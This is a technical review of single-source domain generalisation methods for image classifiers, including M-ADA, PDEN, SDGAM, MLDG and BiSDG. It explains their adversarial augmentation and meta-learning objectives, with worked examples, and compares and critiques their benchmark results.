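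They use a particular kind, the Wasserstein auto-encoder, which Tolstikhin, Bousquet and colleagues (2017), in *Wasserstein Auto-Encoders*, introduced as a way to generate new images. A plain auto-encoder minimises only the reconstruction error, and its codes end up in scattered clusters with gaps between them where the decoder has had no training. The Wasserstein version adds a second term:

$$\min_V\ \mathbb E\,\lVert x-V(x)\rVert_2^2+\lambda\,\mathcal D(Q,P)$$

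Here $Q$ is the distribution of codes across all training images, $P$ is a simple distribution fixed in advance, such as a Gaussian, $\mathcal D$ measures the mismatch between them, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A variational auto-encoder instead pulls each image's codes towards $P$, which makes the codes of different images overlap and harms reconstruction. Matching only the overall distribution to $P$ lets them stay apart. The Wasserstein auto-encoder is named after a theorem that the Wasserstein distance between the real images and the images the decoder produces equals the lowest average reconstruction error over all encoders whose codes follow $P$ exactly. The theorem applies to whole distributions, so the reconstruction error of one altered image is not a Wasserstein distance but the squared difference between the image and its reconstruction.

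An unfamiliar image can still have a low reconstruction error. Bouman and Heskes (2025) prove in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* that a linear auto-encoder can reconstruct points perfectly at any distance from its training data, and they find similar behaviour in non-linear networks. Suppose all the training points lie between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ on a diagonal line, and the auto-encoder has learned to project every point onto that line. It maps $(1,0)$ to $(0.5,0.5)$, a squared error of 0.5. But it reproduces $(10,10)$ exactly, although that point is much further from the training data, because the error depends only on a point's distance from the line.

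This limits M-ADA's coverage more than its safety. The search moves towards high reconstruction error, so it does leave the source, but nothing pushes it in directions where the auto-encoder extrapolates well. Fading an image is probably one such direction, because a faint image has less detail to lose and its squared error usually falls.

### Pulling in one space and pushing in another

The reward and the penalty seem to cancel each other, and in a single space they do. As an illustration, take the one-number image from before, with a loss of slope 2 and $\alpha=4$, and reward the squared shift $s$ directly. The search maximises

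$$2s-\tfrac42 s^2+\beta s^2$$

and the best shift is $s=2/(4-2\beta)$. It is 0.5 at $\beta=0$ and 1 at $\beta=1$, and from $\beta=2$ the shift grows without limit. Setting $\beta=1$ has the same effect as halving $\alpha$, so the new term would achieve nothing that a weaker penalty could not.

Measuring the penalty on features and the reward on pixels lets the search change the background freely while still limiting changes to the shape. Suppose instead that an image consists of two numbers, the shape of the digit and the colour of the background, and that one unit of shape moves the features by 1 while one unit of background moves them by only 0.1. Keep $\alpha=4$ and $\beta=1$, and let the reward count both kinds of pixel change equally. For a shape change of size $s$, the penalty is $2s^2$ and the reward is $s^2$, so the penalty is still larger. For a background change of size $b$, the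 penalty is $0.02b^2$ and the reward is $b^2$, so the search pushes the background as far as the number of ascent steps allows. Without the reward, no single value of $\alpha$ would both discourage shape changes and encourage background changes.

The illustration assumes that the network's features ignore backgrounds. But a network trained on MNIST has never seen a coloured background, and ERM's 52.72% accuracy on MNIST-M suggests that its features react strongly to one. If so, the penalty discourages the very change that the target domain contains.

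Qiao and colleagues present their objective as derived directly from a worst-case problem, whose uncertainty set contains distributions within $\rho$ of the source in feature space and at least some minimum distance away in pixel space. The derivation has gaps, since its pixel distance compares $x'$ with the original $x$, whereas the actual reward compares $x'$ with its own reconstruction. They also tried the plain pixel distance $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2$ as the reward, and it hardly helped. Accuracy on digits was 55.71%, compared with 55.43% for no reward, 58.67% for a plain auto-encoder and 59.49% for the Wasserstein auto-encoder. A likely reason is that the gradient of the plain distance, $2(x'-x)$, is zero at the start and afterwards points in the direction the image has already moved, so it can only extend existing changes.

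Images can also move without changing the distribution. If two images of a 3 turned into each other, the reward would count both movements in full, but the domain would be unchanged. GUD's derivation avoids this problem because it only penalises distance.

### M-ADA's results

On digits, M-ADA improved on GUD for all four targets (accuracy in %):

| Method | SVHN | MNIST-M | SYN | USPS | Average |
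|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.83 | 52.72 | 39.65 | 76.94 | 49.29 |
| GUD | 35.51 | 60.41 | 45.32 | 77.26 | 54.62 |
| M-ADA without the reward | 37.33 | 61.43 | 45.58 | 77.37 | 55.43 |
| M-ADA without the penalty | 41.36 | 67.28 | 47.94 | 78.22 | 58.70 |
| M-ADA | 42.55 | 67.94 | 48.95 | 78.53 | 59.49 |

Removing the reward lowers accuracy by 4.1 points, which is most of M-ADA's lead over GUD. Qiao and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the source and the simulated domains, which was 0.032 without the reward and 0.078 with it. So the reward moved the images further from the source, and accuracy rose with the distance. M-ADA's gain over ERM was 10.2 points, compared with 6.4 for the best version of ME-ADA over its own ERM baseline.

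M-ADA also beat an ensemble of GUD models, which averaged 55.8%. The ensemble has 31.9 million parameters and takes 22.1 milliseconds per prediction, while M-ADA's single network has 4.54 million parameters and takes 3.07 milliseconds.

On CIFAR-10-C the advantage grows with the severity of the corruption. At level 1, M-ADA scored 90.5% and ERM 87.8%. At level 5 the gap was more than nine points, and it varied greatly with the type of corruption:

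| Corruption at level 5 | ERM | GUD | M-ADA without the reward | M-ADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29.01 | 32.43 | 55.07 | 56.88 |
| Shot noise | 35.41 | 36.87 | 59.18 | 60.58 |
| Defocus blur | 53.71 | 56.41 | 44.67 | 61.18 |
| Gaussian blur | 30.74 | 38.33 | 30.53 | 47.34 |
| Saturation | 89.09 | 82.91 | 87.01 | 87.62 |
| Contrast | 36.87 | 31.55 | 27.83 | 29.71 |
| Average over all 19 | 56.15 | 58.26 | 61.92 | 65.59 |

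The very large gains on noise shrink only slightly without the reward, so the auto-encoder is not their cause. The reward mainly helps with blur. It adds 3.67 points to the average over the 19 corruptions, and about four fifths of that comes from the five kinds of blur. Without it, results on defocus, motion and zoom blur are all worse than ERM's. It is not obvious why a reward for poor reconstruction should help with blur in particular.

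M-ADA was less accurate than ERM on contrast (29.71% against 36.87%) and slightly less accurate on saturation and brightness. GUD also did worse than ERM on all three. The auto-encoder's insensitivity to fading does not seem to explain the drop on contrast, because accuracy there is even lower without the reward. Raising the classification loss by gradient ascent apparently produces few images that resemble faded ones, and training on the images it does produce makes the network worse at classifying faded images.

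On SYNTHIA the improvements were smaller. With the highway at dawn as the source, average mIoU was 18.70% for ERM, 19.66% for GUD and 22.33% for M-ADA. M-ADA led GUD by 0.5 points with fog as the source and by 0.6 with spring. Results on some targets got worse. With fog as the source, mIoU on the New York-like city in fog fell from ERM's 34.80% to 32.00%. Qiao and colleagues put the small gains down mainly to the limited number of training images.

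### Whether the labels still fit

Like GUD, M-ADA never checks the label of an altered image. The longer version of the paper, *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source*, explains that the code relies on the assumption that small enough steps leave the label unchanged. The feature-space penalty is therefore the only safeguard against altering an image so much that its label no longer fits.

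*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) describes inputs whose true class changes while the network's internal representation stays the same. For such an input, the penalty is zero even though the label is wrong. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues made small changes to images that altered the class according to human labellers, while adversarially trained networks provably kept their old predictions. Defences against ordinary attacks made this failure more common. M-ADA also teaches a network to give the same answer after an adversarial change, though it isn't a defence of that kind, and it uses that network's features to judge the next change.

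The penalty seems to matter little on digits, where M-ADA scored 58.70% without it, only 0.8 points lower. The small number of ascent steps probably does more to keep the digits legible, as it seems to in GUD. Accuracy alone can't confirm this, though, because a classifier can improve despite some wrong labels. Asking people to label a sample of the altered images would be a more direct test.

The risk of wrong labels grows with the number of simulated domains, $K$. M-ADA generates each new domain from the source and all the earlier simulated domains, so some images are changed several times. It also retrains the auto-encoder on each new domain, which makes that domain familiar and shifts the reward towards changes that no earlier round has made. On digits, accuracy peaked at $K=3$ and fell with every further domain. Qiao and colleagues attribute the fall to unstable training from too many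 adversarial examples and to the accumulated distance from the source, which can leave images that no longer match their labels. Raising $\beta$ past its best value also lowered accuracy slightly.

### A generator trained against the classifier

*Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) trains a network to change the images instead of altering each one separately. The method, PDEN, uses a generator $G$ that turns a source image $x$ and random noise $n$ into a new image $\hat x=G(x,n)$. The generator is an auto-encoder with an extra step between the encoder and decoder. This step normalises the encoded image to a standard mean and spread, then rescales and shifts it by amounts computed from the noise. The decoder turns the result into a picture. These adjustments affect the whole image, so the output tends to differ from the source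 in colour and texture, which is closer to a change of domain than scattered pixel changes are. The generator can also be a network that warps the image geometrically.

The generator's training minimises, in simplified form,

$$\ell(\theta;(\hat x,y))+w_{1}\lVert x-C(\hat x)\rVert_2-w_{2}L_{\text{con}}(x,\hat x)-w_{3}\lVert G(x,n_1)-G(x,n_2)\rVert_2$$

The first two terms help preserve the image's label. One is the ordinary classification loss on the generated image, which the generator lowers, whereas GUD and M-ADA raise it. The other penalises changes that a second generator, $C$, cannot undo when it tries to turn $\hat x$ back into $x$. The last term favours different outputs for different noise.

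The adversarial part is $L_{\text{con}}$, a contrastive loss. It is low when the classifier's representation of $\hat x$ is closer to that of its own original than to those of other images in the batch. The classifier is trained to lower this loss and the generator to raise it, although Li and colleagues use a similar function to train the generator because $L_{\text{con}}$ itself makes convergence difficult. The switch from classification loss to contrastive loss matters because raising the classification loss on a 7 moves it towards some other digit, which can make its label wrong. The contrastive loss can also rise when the altered 7 comes to resemble a different 7 more than its own original, in which case the label stays correct.

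PDEN makes up to 20 simulated domains on digits, each with a newly initialised generator, and retrains the classifier after each one. Accuracy rose quickly over the first few domains and then levelled off. It did not decline, as M-ADA's did after three domains. Li and colleagues conclude that PDEN's domains are safer. The lack of decline could also be because every PDEN generator starts from the original source images, so changes do not accumulate from one round to the next.

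Neither protective term is an independent check. The classifier used to judge the generated images is also trained on them with their original labels. A generator could, for example, turn every 3 into a red 8 and every 8 into a red 3. The classifier could then learn the usual meanings for black-and-white digits and swapped meanings for red ones, so the classification loss would be low. The second generator could undo the swap perfectly, so its term would be low as well. The colour change makes this possible, since without it identical images would need opposite labels. The protection therefore weakens as the generated domain becomes easier to tell apart from the source. Such a swap need not occur in practice, and raising the weight of the reversal term did improve accuracy on the three more distant digit targets.

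A more recent method, *Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization*, avoids learned changes altogether and builds each simulated domain from a fixed set of standard transformations, grouped into texture, lighting and geometry. The labels then depend on the designer's choice of transformations, which a person can at least inspect. (Rotation by 180 degrees is fine for photographs of cars and turns a 6 into a 9.)

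PDEN scored well above M-ADA on digits, averaging 74.77% against 59.49%, with gains of 19.7 points on SVHN and 20.4 on SYN. On CIFAR-10-C the two methods were nearly level at severity 1 (90.62% and 90.5%), but at severity 5 PDEN scored 77.47% and M-ADA 65.59%. On SYNTHIA, PDEN raised average mIoU from 22.33% to 32.24% with the highway at dawn as the source, but only from 37.47% to 38.49% with spring. These gains can't be attributed to the generator alone, because PDEN also uses the contrastive loss to train the classifier. The scores for ERM, GUD and M-ADA match those of Qiao and colleagues to the last decimal, so they appear to be copied rather than rerun under PDEN's conditions.

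Training up to 20 generators also takes more computation. Zhang and colleagues object to generative methods in general because they are computationally demanding and because their samples often lack quality and diversity, in which case a classifier can overfit to the synthetic images.

### Moving features instead of images

Yan, Heidari and Guo (2025), in *Single Domain Generalization with Adversarial Memory*, do not generate images at all. Their method, SDGAM, keeps a bank of feature vectors, about a tenth as many as there are training images, and describes every new image partly in terms of the bank. It first trains the network briefly in the ordinary way, sorts the features of the training images into clusters and fills the bank with samples from each cluster. At every later update it generates new vectors. It takes the feature vector $z$ of a training image and moves it repeatedly by

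$$z\leftarrow z+\eta_t\,\nabla_z\,\ell(z,y)+\sqrt{2\eta_t}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and the step size $\eta_t$ shrinks over time. The gradient raises the classification loss and the noise spreads the vectors out. The new vectors replace 70% of the bank, starting with the vectors on which the classifier is most certain.

To classify an image with features $z$, SDGAM compares $z$ with every vector $z_i$ in the bank, converts the similarities into positive weights $a_i$ that sum to 1, and computes the mixture $\sum_i a_i z_i$. The classifier receives $z$ concatenated with the mixture, during both training and testing. Because the mixture is a weighted average, this half of the classifier's input always lies in the convex hull of the stored vectors, however unusual the test image is.

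The training label is also a mixture, half from the image's own label and half from the stored vectors' labels in proportion to their weights. If 80% of the weight falls on vectors labelled 3 and 20% on vectors labelled 8, an image of a 3 gets the label "0.9 three, 0.1 eight". This softens the training signal where classes lie close together, but it assumes the stored labels are correct. Each adversarial vector keeps the label of the image it started from, and SDGAM has no distance penalty or reversal test, so only the shrinking steps limit how far the vector drifts towards another class. People can't check by eye whether the label still fits, because the result is a feature vector that may not correspond to any possible image.

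On digits, SDGAM averaged 80.5% and PDEN 74.8% in the same comparison, although PDEN remained ahead on MNIST-M (82.2% to 79.8%). When Yan and colleagues removed the adversarial step in an ablation, so that the bank contained only ordinary MNIST features, accuracy was still 77.7%. Removing the loss that uses the bank left something equivalent to ERM, and accuracy fell to 51.7%. So 26 of the 28.8 points gained over that baseline come from the bank and its mixed labels, and fewer than three from moving features away from the source. Even a model trained with the bank but tested without it scored 76.3%. A 26-point gain with no simulated domain is surprising, and it fits badly with the idea that single-source training mainly lacks distance from the source.

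The margins are narrower on harder data. Trained on the photographs in PACS, SDGAM averaged 59.9% over the other three styles, compared with 59.6% for the best earlier method tested. The standard deviation on each style was 0.8 or 0.9 points over five runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Trained on the photographs in DomainNet, which has 345 classes, SDGAM averaged 28.7% over the other five domains, compared with 24.3% for GUD. On quick doodles, one of those five domains, SDGAM reached 7.2% and GUD reached 4.3%.

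## Meta-learning across simulated domains

The simplest way to use simulated domains is to add their images to the training set and minimise the average loss, as GUD does. M-ADA instead uses meta-learning, which means training a model so that a later learning step goes well. Meta-learning began with a different problem. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) wanted networks that could learn a new task from very little data, such as recognising a Segway from one or a few examples after training on many other kinds of object.

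Their method, MAML, trains on many tasks. For each task $i$, it takes a gradient step on a few examples and then measures the loss of the stepped weights on new examples from the same task. It adjusts the starting weights $\theta$ to lower these losses:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i L_i\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla L_i(\theta)\big)$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss on task $i$ and $\alpha$ is the step size. The method produces weights that a short round of fine-tuning can improve a great deal. The update takes extra computation because it needs the gradient of an expression that already contains a gradient.

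In domain generalisation there are no target examples to fine-tune on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, therefore changed what happens after the step. Their method, MLDG, needs several source domains. At every iteration it splits them into meta-train domains, with average loss $F$, and meta-test domains, with average loss $G$. It takes a trial step on the meta-train domains and measures how the stepped weights do on the meta-test domains, which play the part of an unseen target:

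$$\min_\theta\ F(\theta)+\beta\,G\big(\theta-\alpha\nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

The weight $\beta$ balances the two losses. MLDG takes a gradient step on some domains and measures the loss on others, whereas MAML does both on the same task. If photographs and cartoons are the meta-train domains and sketches the meta-test domain, the objective is low only when learning from photographs and cartoons also helps with sketches. MLDG uses the trial step only to compute the objective, and applies the trained model to the target domain without fine-tuning.

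On PACS, with three styles for training and the fourth for testing, MLDG reached an average accuracy of 70.01%, compared with 67.24% for ordinary training on the pooled styles. When Li and colleagues set $\alpha$ to zero, which removes the trial step and leaves a plain sum of the two losses, accuracy was 67.93%. The trial step therefore added about two points. However, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* compared MLDG, ERM and seven other algorithms on seven datasets with equal tuning effort, and no algorithm beat ERM by a significant margin.

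### M-ADA's update

With one source domain there is nothing to split. Qiao and colleagues use simulated domains as a substitute: the source is always the meta-train domain, and the simulated domains, which M-ADA makes by gradient ascent on source images, are always the meta-test domains. Write $L_S$ for the loss on the source and $L_k$ for the loss on simulated domain $k$. After generating a new domain, M-ADA does the following:

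1. It takes a trial step on the source, $\hat\theta=\theta-\eta\nabla L_S(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
2. It computes the loss of the stepped weights, $L_k(\hat\theta)$, on each simulated domain made so far.
3. It returns to the original weights and updates them once on the sum of all the losses:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big[L_S(\theta)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k(\hat\theta)\Big]$$

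The gradient in the last step is taken with respect to $\theta$, so it includes the effect of $\theta$ on the trial step. Each domain has the same weight in the sum. With three simulated domains, altered images therefore count three times as much as source images. (A later extension of M-ADA keeps this update but makes its simulated domains with learned noise.)

### What the trial step rewards

Li and colleagues explain the effect of the trial step with a first-order Taylor expansion, and the same derivation works for M-ADA. Let $g_S=\nabla L_S(\theta)$ and $g_k=\nabla L_k(\theta)$ be the gradients at the original weights. For a small step,

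$$L_k(\theta-\eta g_S)\ \approx\ L_k(\theta)-\eta\,g_S\cdot g_k$$

and M-ADA's objective becomes

$$L_S(\theta)+\sum_k L_k(\theta)-\eta\sum_k g_S\cdot g_k$$

Without the last term, this is ordinary training on the source and simulated images together. The last term rewards gradients that point the same way. The dot product $g_S\cdot g_k$ is positive when a step that lowers the source loss also lowers the loss on domain $k$, and negative when that step raises the loss on domain $k$.

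For example, take a network with two weights, a source gradient of $(1,0)$ and $\eta=0.1$. The trial step changes the weights by $(-0.1,0)$. If the simulated domain has gradient $(1,1)$, the dot product is 1 and the step lowers the simulated loss by about 0.1. If it has gradient $(-1,1)$, the dot product is $-1$ and the same step raises the simulated loss by about 0.1. Suppose these two cases occur at different settings of the weights, but the source loss is the same at both settings and so is the simulated loss. The ordinary training objective is then equal at the two settings, while M-ADA's objective is about 0.2 lower at the one where the dot product is positive.

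The hope is that gradients agree on features that will also work in other domains. A weight that responds to the shape of a 7 lowers the loss on both black-and-white and coloured digits, so both gradients push it in the same direction. A weight that relies on the black background may lower the loss on the source domain but raise it on a digit with a red background.

The effect may be modest, though. The reward is proportional to $\eta$, which is 0.0001 in M-ADA's digit experiments. At that value the difference between the two settings is 0.0002 instead of 0.2. Real networks have far more than two weights, and their gradients can have much larger dot products, so the term need not be negligible even when multiplied by such a small factor. The reward also shrinks as training succeeds. When the network classifies the source images correctly and with confidence, $g_S$ is close to zero, so the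 trial step barely changes the weights and the method becomes ordinary training on the enlarged dataset.

The dot product also depends on the lengths of the gradients. Doubling $g_k$ doubles the reward without changing its direction, so steeper losses can look like better agreement. Li and colleagues tested a variant of MLDG that rewards the cosine of the angle between the gradients, which depends only on direction. It scored 68.43% on PACS, only half a point above the version with no trial step and well below the original's 70.01%. This suggests that agreement in direction is not the whole reason for MLDG's gain. The expansion describes what the objective rewards to a first approximation, but it may not explain the accuracy.

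### How much the trial step adds

Qiao and colleagues trained M-ADA with and without the meta-learning scheme. The scheme raised average accuracy on Digits by 0.94 points (58.55% to 59.49%) and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity by 1.37 points (64.22% to 65.59%). The auto-encoder reward for moving away from the source added 4.1 and 3.7 points on the same benchmarks, so most of M-ADA's advantage comes from the images it generates rather than from how it trains on them.

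Nearly two thirds of the gain from meta-learning on Digits comes from USPS, the target most like the source, which is odd for a method intended to prepare the network for large shifts. Accuracy on USPS rose from 76.12% to 78.53%, while SVHN gained 1.1 points and MNIST-M and SYN gained 0.2 or less. Without meta-learning, M-ADA did slightly worse on USPS than ERM, which scored 76.94%. One possible explanation is that training on adversarial images reduces accuracy on images like the source, and that the trial step limits this damage by discouraging updates that help with one kind of image but hurt with the other.

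On CIFAR-10-C the gain is also concentrated in a few corruptions. Accuracy rose by 6.1 points on Gaussian blur, 5.1 on impulse noise and 4.3 on defocus blur, which together account for 60% of the total gain. It fell slightly on five of the 19 corruptions, including snow and glass blur. The standard deviation of M-ADA's average at this severity is 1.2 points, about the size of the gain, so an estimate from a few runs could easily overstate or understate it.

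Qiao and colleagues also credit meta-learning with more stable training, and their plots show less variation when it is used. However, the plots cover only four corruptions, all of them types of noise (Gaussian, speckle, impulse and shot). At the highest severity on CIFAR-10-C, M-ADA's standard deviation is also about half of GUD's (1.2 against 2.5 points), but the two methods use different images as well as different training.

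The M-ADA paper also argues that meta-learning is efficient, because it produces one network whereas GUD's ensemble needs several. But ordinary training on the source and simulated images also produces one network, as it does for a single GUD model, and M-ADA without meta-learning already beats the GUD ensemble.

### Fine-tuning on a few target images

Because the scheme descends from MAML, Qiao and colleagues also expected M-ADA to adapt quickly to a new domain. They trained it on one digit dataset, fine-tuned it on seven or ten labelled images per class from another, and tested it on that second dataset (accuracy in %):

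| Source and target | No target images | 7 per class | 10 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPS to MNIST | 71.19 | 92.33 | 93.67 |
| MNIST to SVHN | 36.61 | 56.33 | 57.16 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 60.14 | 89.90 | 91.81 |
| Average | 55.98 | 79.52 | 80.88 |

FADA, a method designed for few-shot adaptation, averaged 75.23% with seven images per class, and CCSA averaged 75.97% with ten. CCSA scored higher than M-ADA on both tasks with MNIST as the target, but its 37.63% on SVHN was far lower than M-ADA's score.

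These results are useful to anyone who can label 70 images from the new domain. Only the scores with no target images measure domain generalisation, because only those keep the target unseen. The average of those scores is the lowest by 23.5 points.

The fine-tuning results also provide little evidence about the effect of meta-learning. Qiao and colleagues did not fine-tune a version of M-ADA without the meta-learning scheme, so the improvement could come entirely from the labelled images. M-ADA's objective also does not reward fast adaptation as MAML's does. MAML measures the loss on a task after a gradient step on that same task, whereas M-ADA measures the loss on a simulated domain after a step on the source domain, so it favours networks that need no step on the new domain. Such a network might still be easy to fine-tune, but the objective gives no particular reason to expect it.

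### Learning to analyse the shift

Once trained, M-ADA's network treats every test image the same way, whatever its domain. In *Meta-causal Learning for Single Domain Generalization*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2023) instead train a model to estimate how each image differs from the source and correct for the difference. Their approach, which they call simulate-analyse-reduce, involves no trial gradient step. "Meta" here refers to learning a procedure for analysing shifts that the model can reuse at test time.

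To simulate a shift, the method uses 16 transformations, each of which changes one image property, such as brightness, contrast, sharpness, noise or rotation. It applies several randomly chosen transformations to every source image, at random strengths, and adds the result to an auxiliary domain. For digits, it leaves out rotation and flipping, which can change a digit's meaning.

The analysis consists of asking how the prediction would change if one property were different. For auxiliary image $x$ and property $k$, the method applies transformation $k$ to $x$ at several strengths, averages the predicted class probabilities, and subtracts this average from the original prediction:

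$$e_k=P(Y\mid x)-P\big(Y\mid x,\ do(V=v_k)\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the class, $V$ is the set of image properties, and $do(V=v_k)$ is causal-inference notation for an intervention on property $k$. Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.60, and this probability averages 0.55 after changes in brightness and 0.30 after added noise. The effects on that class are 0.05 for brightness and 0.30 for noise.

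The method reduces the shift in feature space. For each property, it learns a mapping from the features of an image with that property changed back to the features of the original. A small network turns the effects $e_k$ into weights that sum to 1, and the corrected features are the weighted sum of the mappings' outputs. The model is trained so that the corrected features of an auxiliary image match those of its source image and lead to the correct label. At test time, it repeats the analysis and correction for every target image. With 16 properties and, say, five strengths for each, this requires 80 extra predictions per image.

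The causal language is stronger than the calculation supports. Adding noise to an image shows how sensitive the classifier is to more noise, but not whether noise is what separates the image from the source domain, because a clean photograph may be just as sensitive. The network that turns effects into weights has to use the auxiliary domain, where the true changes are known, to learn how effects relate to those changes.

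Chen and colleagues report an average of 78.82% on Digits, four points above PDEN, and 84.52% at the highest severity of CIFAR-10-C, seven points above it. Their ablation on PACS shows where the gains come from. Each column names the single training style, and the scores are averages over the other three styles:

| Version | Art | Cartoon | Sketch | Photo | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source images only | 71.26 | 67.64 | 43.97 | 36.99 | 54.97 |
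| With transformed images | 75.28 | 78.46 | 59.45 | 56.09 | 67.32 |
| With alignment, without analysis | 71.64 | 72.78 | 57.11 | 52.02 | 63.39 |
| Full method | 77.13 | 80.14 | 62.55 | 59.60 | 69.86 |

Adding the transformed images to ordinary training accounts for 12.4 of the 14.9 points gained. Pulling auxiliary features towards source features without the analysis lowers accuracy by 3.9 points, which Chen and colleagues put down to forcing a match without regard to what caused the difference. The full method recovers this loss and adds 2.5 points to what the transformations achieve alone. That is a real contribution, though the causal weighting may not deserve all the credit. A version that gave all 16 mappings equal weight would help to separate the two. (The starting point is also in doubt, since the paper's main comparison lists ERM on PACS at 60.70%, 5.7 points above its own source-only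 network.)

Chen and colleagues illustrate the analysis with CIFAR-10-C photographs that have Gaussian noise. The model gives its largest weight to the noise mapping, and this weight grows with the severity of the corruption. But Gaussian noise is one of the 16 properties in the training set, so the illustration shows the model recognising a shift it was trained on, which is easier than analysing an unfamiliar one. Brightness and contrast also appear in both the training transformations and the test corruptions, which probably contributes to the high scores on CIFAR-10-C.

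### Two nested problems

*Bi-Level Optimization for Single Domain Generalization* also adjusts the features to the domain, and again uses the trial step to learn how. Its method, BiSDG, has two parts with separate training objectives. The task network, with weights $\theta$, extracts features and classifies images. The prompt encoder, with weights $\omega$, takes the features of a batch of images from one domain and produces a scale and a shift for each feature. BiSDG standardises the features using the batch's mean and spread, applies the scale and shift, and passes both the adjusted and original features to the classifier.

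The two parts solve nested problems:

$$\min_{\omega}\ L_{\text{out}}\big(\omega,\theta^*(\omega)\big)\qquad\text{where}\qquad \theta^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\theta}\ L_{\text{in}}(\theta,\omega)$$

The inner problem is to use the source domain to find the best task network for a fixed prompt encoder. Its loss $L_{\text{in}}$ combines the classification loss with a penalty for predictions that change when an adversarial search alters the image slightly. The outer problem is to find the prompt encoder whose matching task network performs best on five simulated domains, each made with three standard transformations. One domain combines changes in hue and contrast with solarisation to imitate different lighting and sensors.

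Fully solving the inner problem for every candidate encoder would take too long, so BiSDG approximates $\theta^*$ with one gradient step on the source. It then measures the updated network's loss on the simulated domains, as M-ADA does. M-ADA changes the whole network to lower this loss, but BiSDG changes only the prompt encoder, so its task network never trains on the transformed images. To avoid second derivatives, BiSDG computes the inner loss's gradient with respect to $\omega$ at two slightly different values of $\theta$ and uses the difference between the two gradients.

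The paper uses this separation because training both parts jointly on everything could produce a network that ignores the domain information and behaves like plain data augmentation. Its ablations don't test this, since they all keep the bi-level scheme and include no jointly trained version. They do show that BiSDG's lead depends on the adversarial penalty. Accuracy on Digits is 82.7% for the full method, 81.2% without standardisation and 79.2% without the adversarial penalty, which is below the 80.1% of AdvST, the best earlier method in the comparison.

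Two features of the set-up make the results harder to interpret. The prompt encoder needs a batch of images from one domain, so at test time it presumably uses unlabelled target images, and each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch. Methods that classify each image separately do not have that information. The paper also varies four settings, including the number of simulated domains and the weight of the adversarial penalty, and all its experiments use the values that gave the highest accuracy on SYN, one of the target domains. Accuracy changed little for two of the settings, so any advantage from using these values may be small.

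### Only the simulated shifts

Finn and colleagues assume in MAML that the training tasks and new tasks come from the same distribution, so good performance after a gradient step on the training tasks is evidence of good performance on new ones. Single-source methods cannot make this assumption, because simulated domains and real targets such as SVHN are not drawn from a common distribution. The survey *Domain generalization through meta-learning* (Gholamzadeh Khoee, Yu and Feldt, 2024) lists among the main challenges for meta-learning too little diversity in the training tasks and test domains that differ greatly from the training domains. Both problems are severe with a single source, because every simulated domain is made by altering the same images.

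In the two-weight example, suppose every simulated domain has gradient $(1,1)$, which is fully consistent with M-ADA's reward, while the real target has gradient $(-1,1)$. The step on the source that lowers the simulated losses by 0.1 then raises the target loss by 0.1. The meta-learning objective has no term that could reflect this increase, however many simulated domains of the same kind it includes.

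M-ADA's loss of accuracy on contrast looks like a case of this sort. Meta-learning recovers only part of the loss, raising accuracy from 26.30% to 29.71%, still well below ERM's 36.87%.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the choice of simulated shifts also mattered more than the analysis of them. Their full method averaged 60.12% on PACS when limited to the four geometric transformations, 62.49% with four randomly chosen photometric ones, which change colour, light or noise, and 69.86% with all 16. The gap between geometric transformations alone and the full set was widest with photographs as the source, at 43.34% against 59.60%.

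The BiSDG paper describes earlier methods as a kind of lottery, in which a model does well on targets that resemble its augmented data and badly on the rest. BiSDG's prompt encoder is meant to avoid this by adapting to each domain. But the encoder learns how to adapt from five simulated domains, so it must extrapolate to adjust to a domain unlike any of them.

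## Uncertainty-guided augmentation of features and labels

For a given network, M-ADA's search produces one altered version of each image per round. Uncertain single domain generalization (Uncertain SDG) extends M-ADA by learning a probability distribution over alterations and drawing new ones from it throughout training. It alters features inside the network instead of pixels and softens the labels of the altered examples. *Uncertainty-guided Model Generalization to Unseen Domains* (Qiao and Peng, 2021) gives the fullest description of the method, and *Out-of-Domain Generalization from a Single Source* presents it alongside M-ADA.

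### Learned noise in the features

Let $h$ be a feature, one of the numbers that a convolutional layer outputs for an image. A small auxiliary network computes a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for the noise on this feature. The method draws a number $e$ from the Gaussian distribution with that mean and spread, and adds a positive version of it to the feature:

$$h^+=h+\text{Softplus}(e),\qquad e\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma)$$

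Softplus, $\ln(1+\exp(e))$, turns any number into a positive one. Qiao and Peng include it to stabilise training. Suppose $h=2$, $\mu=1$ and $\sigma=0.5$. A draw of $e=1.4$ has a Softplus of 1.62, which is added to $h$ to give a feature of 3.62. A second draw of 0.8 gives 3.17.

The noise can therefore only raise a feature. Even a draw of zero adds 0.69, so the auxiliary network has to output a strongly negative mean to leave a feature almost unchanged. Softplus also makes the spread affect how far features move on average, as well as how much the draws differ. When the mean is zero, the average addition is about 0.8 at a spread of 1 and about 4 at a spread of 10.

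The auxiliary network learns to choose $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by maximising

$$\ell(\theta;(h^+,y))-\beta\lVert z-z^+\rVert_2^2$$

where $z$ and $z^+$ are the features near the network's output without and with the noise. This is essentially GUD's objective, but GUD runs a separate search for every image, whereas the auxiliary network learns one function that supplies noise for all of them. It also does without M-ADA's auto-encoder. Qiao and Peng argue that the spread grows during training, so that the network meets easy alterations first and hard ones later. Their evidence is a set of plots from two moments early in training on MNIST, 20 iterations apart.

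The same plots show most of the noise in the background of the image, where it is unlikely to change the digit. M-ADA's reward was meant to encourage this kind of change, but a few plotted examples cannot establish that the labels stay valid in general. For digits, Qiao and Peng add noise after both convolutional layers, but for CIFAR-10 they add it only after the first, because noise in later layers severely reduced accuracy. They attribute this to the noise's large effect on the features that carry the image's meaning.

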